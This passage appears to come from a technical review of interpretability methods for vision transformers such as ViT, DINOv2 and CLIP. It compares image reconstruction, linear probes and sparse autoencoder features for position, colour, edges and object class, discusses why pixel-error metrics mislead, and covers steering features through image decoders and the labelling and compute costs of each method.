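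| Position | ViT-B/16, last block: noise in a token stays in its own square | DINOv2 Base, up to layer 8: exact position almost perfect | DINOv2 Base, output: left, right and bottom of the image |
| Depth and edges | | ViT-B/16: edges best at layer 5, depth at layers 5 and 8, both weaker at layer 12 | DINOv2 Base, output: object borders and several depth cues |
| Object class | ViT-B/16, last block: network classifies 60% of rebuilt images correctly | Supervised ViT-B, last block: good for familiar images | Supervised ViT, late layers: many object features |

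The reconstructions and the SAE features seem to disagree about colour. A stop sign recoloured green stays green in reconstructions from the ViT's last block, whereas SAE colour features are most prominent in the early layers. The closest thing to a probe result comes from Allakhverdov and colleagues, who used a linear map to dim blue in the last hidden state of SigLIP2. Each application corresponds to reducing blue to 0.9 of its strength, so the 12 that they tried in a row correspond to leaving 0.9¹², or 28%, of the blue. The blue faded gradually, which suggests that colour has a simple linear form at the end of that network. The same may not be true of the supervised ViT, but a linear probe for the average colour of a patch would be a simple way to test it.

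Reconstruction and linear readouts differ on fine detail because they allow different amounts of computation. If the last layer holds much of the detail in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can recover, it can score badly with Krishna Kumar's linear decoder and still yield recognisable photographs. The SAE evidence is only partial, because a corner feature shows that the layer represents corners but not how many corners of a particular photograph it has kept.

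All three methods find information about position, but not quite the same information. A decoder receives the tokens in a fixed order, so it can place each one without reading its position from the activations. The noise experiment shows that a ViT's patch tokens keep describing their own patches, and Rathjens and colleagues saw similar results for DeiT III and Swin. The experiment doesn't show that a token encodes its own coordinates. Fel and colleagues tested this by applying linear decoders to DINOv2. They found that roughly two dimensions of position remain in its last layers, which agrees well with their three SAE features for the left, right and bottom of the image.

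**Depth and edges.** The reconstruction cell is empty because visible outlines in a rebuilt image do not measure edges or depth. A researcher could run a depth estimator on the original photographs and their reconstructions and compare the results, but the comparison would be hard to interpret because a decoder trained on many photographs might add plausible perspective.

Probes and reconstructions disagree about edges in supervised ViTs. In Sanghavi's network, a probe can hardly read boundaries better at layer 12 than with random weights, yet objects keep their shapes in reconstructions from the last block of a similar network. One likely reason is that the probe uses a single token, while the decoder can compare neighbouring ones. If one token describes white fur and the next describes grass, the decoder can draw a border between them even if neither token encodes one. Giving the probe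 the eight surrounding tokens as well would test this explanation. The border features in DINOv2's output don't resolve the disagreement, since they probably reflect its different training.

The three methods agree most about object class. In supervised ViTs, the network can still classify images reconstructed from late layers, linear probes easily decode familiar classes from those layers, and sparse autoencoders find many object features in them.

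*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides further evidence. For each image, Kim and colleagues took the 100 features in each layer that their circuit method ranked highest, then measured how many of those features two images shared. They used the Dice score, which is 0.40 if two images share 40 of their 100 features, and subtracted the overlap expected by chance. Images of the same class shared more features in later layers, while images of different classes continued to share few. The pattern held for the supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Part of this pattern comes from how the features were selected. The method traces each circuit back from the score of the image's own class, so two images of foxes will tend to share the features that raise the fox score, especially near the output. Comparing all the active features, regardless of class, would avoid this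 problem.

### Recognisable images from abstract layers

A decoder can rebuild a recognisable image with the right colours from late layers, even if those layers mostly represent objects. A small share of the features can still carry a lot of information, and the visual detail could be in several places.

Some of the information in an activation could be in the SAE's reconstruction error. In the example of brightness and the mark, the SAE misses only 5% of the activation variance, but that 5% contains the whole brightness signal. An image decoder uses the complete activation, including the part the SAE misses.

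Combinations of features could also carry detail. People name a feature by what its most strongly activating images have in common, but a decoder can use the exact strengths of all the features on all 196 patches. The strengths of "fur" and "snout" on a single patch may together give far more information than either name suggests.

Object features can't fully account for colour. They could explain the green of an ordinary Granny Smith, but not the colour of a recoloured stop sign. The last block must therefore hold colour separately from object identity, either in colour features that make up a small share of the dictionary or in what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

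Much of this information plausibly stays in the residual stream from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues found that many strongly linked features in neighbouring layers of their circuits also have similar directions. They take this as a sign that the skip connections carry features forward. A late layer can then gain object features without losing the earlier ones, although the earlier ones make up a smaller share of the total.

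Onoo and colleagues argue more generally that a network can form abstract categories and keep fine detail at the same time. For each image, they measured the largest distortion of a layer's activations from which they could still recover the picture. In VGG19, correctly classified images could be recovered from more distorted activations than misclassified ones, particularly in the later layers. This is suggestive at most, because the comparison had only eight images in each group and VGG19 is a convolutional network. Images of random noise could not be recovered after any distortion, but this may partly reflect the deep image prior, which favours smooth pictures.

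A direct test would combine an SAE with inversion by splitting each activation h into the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and the error h − ĥ, then training a separate image decoder on each part. If only the decoder for the error could reproduce the green of the stop sign, the SAE would have missed the colour. If the decoder for ĥ could reproduce it, the SAE's features would contain it, whatever labels people had given them.

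### Pixel error and recognisable content

The example also shows why a reconstruction with a low pixel error can be a poor guide to what the layer represents. In photographs, gradual changes in brightness and colour account for much of the pixel variance, while a small detail may determine what the picture shows. An eye that covers 10 by 10 pixels takes up 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image, so a decoder could replace it with fur and barely increase the squared error. Conversely, making every pixel brighter by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.01 without changing what the picture shows.

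The modular and end-to-end decoders of Rathjens and colleagues make it possible to compare the scores while the activations stay the same.

| Network and stage | Decoder | Pixel error | Structural similarity | Accuracy on rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, last block | Modular | 0.0094 | 0.45 | 60% |
| ViT, last block | End-to-end | 0.0075 | 0.64 | 60% |
| DeiT III, last block | Modular | 0.0112 | 0.36 | 67% |
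| DeiT III, last block | End-to-end | 0.0048 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Swin, stage 3 | Modular | 0.0078 | 0.59 | 66% |
| Swin, stage 3 | End-to-end | 0.0078 | 0.60 | 49% |

Pixel error predicts recognisable content poorly. For DeiT III, the end-to-end decoder more than halves the pixel error, but the network classifies the reconstructed images no better. For Swin, the two decoders have the same pixel error and almost the same structural similarity, yet classification accuracy on their reconstructions differs by 17 points.

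Accuracy has its own bias, because the network under study also classifies the rebuilt images. If that network doesn't use a detail, the detail can disappear from the images without affecting the score. Realism scores can also mislead. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. At DETR's decoder stage, the modular images have an FID of 156, compared with 310 for the end-to-end ones, even though their pixel error is higher (0.094 against 0.064). The modular images look more like photographs in general, but not more like the input photographs.

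Matching activations instead of pixels doesn't remove the problem. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) steers a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, towards a picture with the same CLIP features as a given photograph. The CLIP version it uses is built on a ResNet-50 rather than a ViT. Every generated image matched the target features more closely than the nearest real image did. Even so, one lacked a rocking chair that was a main object in the original, and the grey fox in another was unrecognisable.

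The paper treats such failures as possible signs of flaws in CLIP's feature space. That may be right, but the small remaining distance could also lie along a direction that encodes the chair, because squared distance gives most weight to directions along which activations differ a lot. In the example, an image with the right mark and the wrong brightness has an expected h that differs from the target's by only 1, while one with the wrong mark differs by 10. A researcher could check whether CLIP's features fail to encode the chair by testing whether a probe for chairs gives the same output for the original image and its reconstruction.

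### Turning features into pictures

Researchers can also combine the methods, for example by editing an SAE feature and rendering the result with an image decoder. The rendered image shows what the edit does, so they don't have to infer it from the photographs that activate the feature.

CLIP was a natural place to start because image generators were already using its vectors. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) trains a diffusion decoder to invert CLIP's image encoder. The decoder turns one image's vector into new images with similar content, which the paper proposes as a way to see which features CLIP recognises and which it disregards. This method works best when several images are generated from the same vector. The vector doesn't determine the features that vary between them, but features that stay the same may come from the vector or may be ones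 the decoder always produces.

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on 1.4 million CLIP image vectors. About 35% of its 163,000 features were ever active, including features for golden retrievers, two of something, and image borders. Daujotas edited the features and generated images from the edited vectors. For many features, the same name described both the images that activated the feature and the change that editing it made to the generated images. Edits could also be combined, for example to transfer a subject from one image to another. A follow-up post, *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating and Controlling CLIP*, used automatically generated labels and presented the work as a step towards controlling such generators.

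This agreement between cause and effect is better evidence for a feature's name than its activating images alone. But the effect is on the generator, so it shows that the direction carries information a generator can use. It doesn't show whether CLIP uses that information for its own task of matching images with texts.

The generator also adds content of its own. In the brightness example, if h₁ is 0.5, the probability that the image is bright is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. A decoder trained with squared error would output an image of intermediate brightness, slightly closer to bright than dark. An ideal diffusion decoder would produce a fully bright image 62% of the time and a fully dark one 38% of the time, and neither image would show that the brightness was uncertain. Over many images, this decoder would get the brightness right only about 60% of the time, less often than the probe, which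 always picks the more likely answer.

For the same reason, strengthening "golden retriever" may produce a dog on a sunny lawn even if the feature has nothing to do with lawns. Three precautions would help to separate the feature from the decoder's habits:

- generating several images from each edited vector, to see what changes by chance
- repeating the edit with random directions of the same size
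- running the generated image back through the encoder, to check whether the intended feature has increased and others have stayed the same

Gu and colleagues used a trained decoder for edits in DINOv3 and measured how often the target feature moved in the intended direction. Patch features often failed to do so.

Another remedy is to give the decoder less context, so that it has less opportunity to invent content. Rathjens and colleagues' standard decoder for DETR had hidden the noisy tokens, so they also tried one that rebuilds each patch from its own token alone. The images were much worse, but the damaged places were easier to identify.

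Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the decoder without the colour edits and fitted the edits on different images without using the decoder, so the decoder can't have learned to swap colours in response to an edit. They acknowledge that an edited activation may still fall in a region that the training images hardly cover, where the decoder's output can be implausible or inconsistent.

Some later work puts the SAE inside the image generator. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trains SAEs in the transformer blocks of a text-to-image diffusion model and changes the strength of single features while the model generates a picture. Olson and colleagues also steered generated images with SAE features. No separate decoder comes between the edit and the picture, so the picture directly shows an effect on the model under study. To avoid picking only impressive examples, *One-Step is Enough* also shows the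 first and last five features of each block, which amount to a random sample because the SAEs start from random values. It also finds that switching a feature on everywhere in the image is a poor test in one block whose features usually act locally. These results explain image generators but reveal little about the layers of a ViT that only takes images in.

### Labels, training and computing time

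The methods also need human work at different stages. Probes need labels before training, SAE features need names after it, and someone has to look at the reconstructed images or choose a metric to score them.

| Method | Labels | What the researcher trains | Example of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | None | Nothing | 10,000 steps per image |
| Trained decoder | None | 86 million weights for ViT-B/16 | 377 minutes per pass through ImageNet |
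| Linear probe | A new set for each property | 769 weights for depth | 675 training photographs with measured depth |
| SAE | Names after training | Often tens of millions of weights per layer | Half a day per layer |

An image search needs no computation up front but is slow for every picture. Onoo and colleagues used 10,000 steps per image, each of which runs the network forwards and then backwards. Sanghavi's depth experiment needed only one forward run for each of its 1,449 photographs, which provided the activations of every layer. Searching for a single image therefore takes more runs than collecting the activations for that whole experiment.

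A trained decoder reverses this, taking a long time to train but almost no time per picture. The modular decoder for ViT-B/16 took 377 minutes per pass through ImageNet on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. Rathjens and colleagues trained most of their modules for 100 passes, which would take 26 days at that speed. They report that most were already good after 20 passes, or about five days, and say that careful tuning could reduce these times. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained their decoder with 40 passes through 115,000 photographs, or 4.6 million images in all, compared with about 120 million for 100 passes through ImageNet.

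Probes are small enough to train in large numbers. For each of the two properties, Sanghavi trained 52 probes, one for each combination of 13 layers, linear or nonlinear probe, and trained or random network. Labelling the data takes the most effort. In the boundary dataset, typically four to nine people outlined the objects in each photograph. The 200 training photographs provided 39,200 labelled patches, but another property would need its own labels.

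Naming SAE features takes a long time. At one minute per feature, the 6,600 features that Kim and colleagues labelled would take 110 hours, not counting the repeated cross-checks. Repeating the training is also slow. At half a day per layer, training one set of SAEs for the 12 layers of a ViT takes six days on a single graphics card. Training five sets with different random starts, to see which features recur, takes 30 days.
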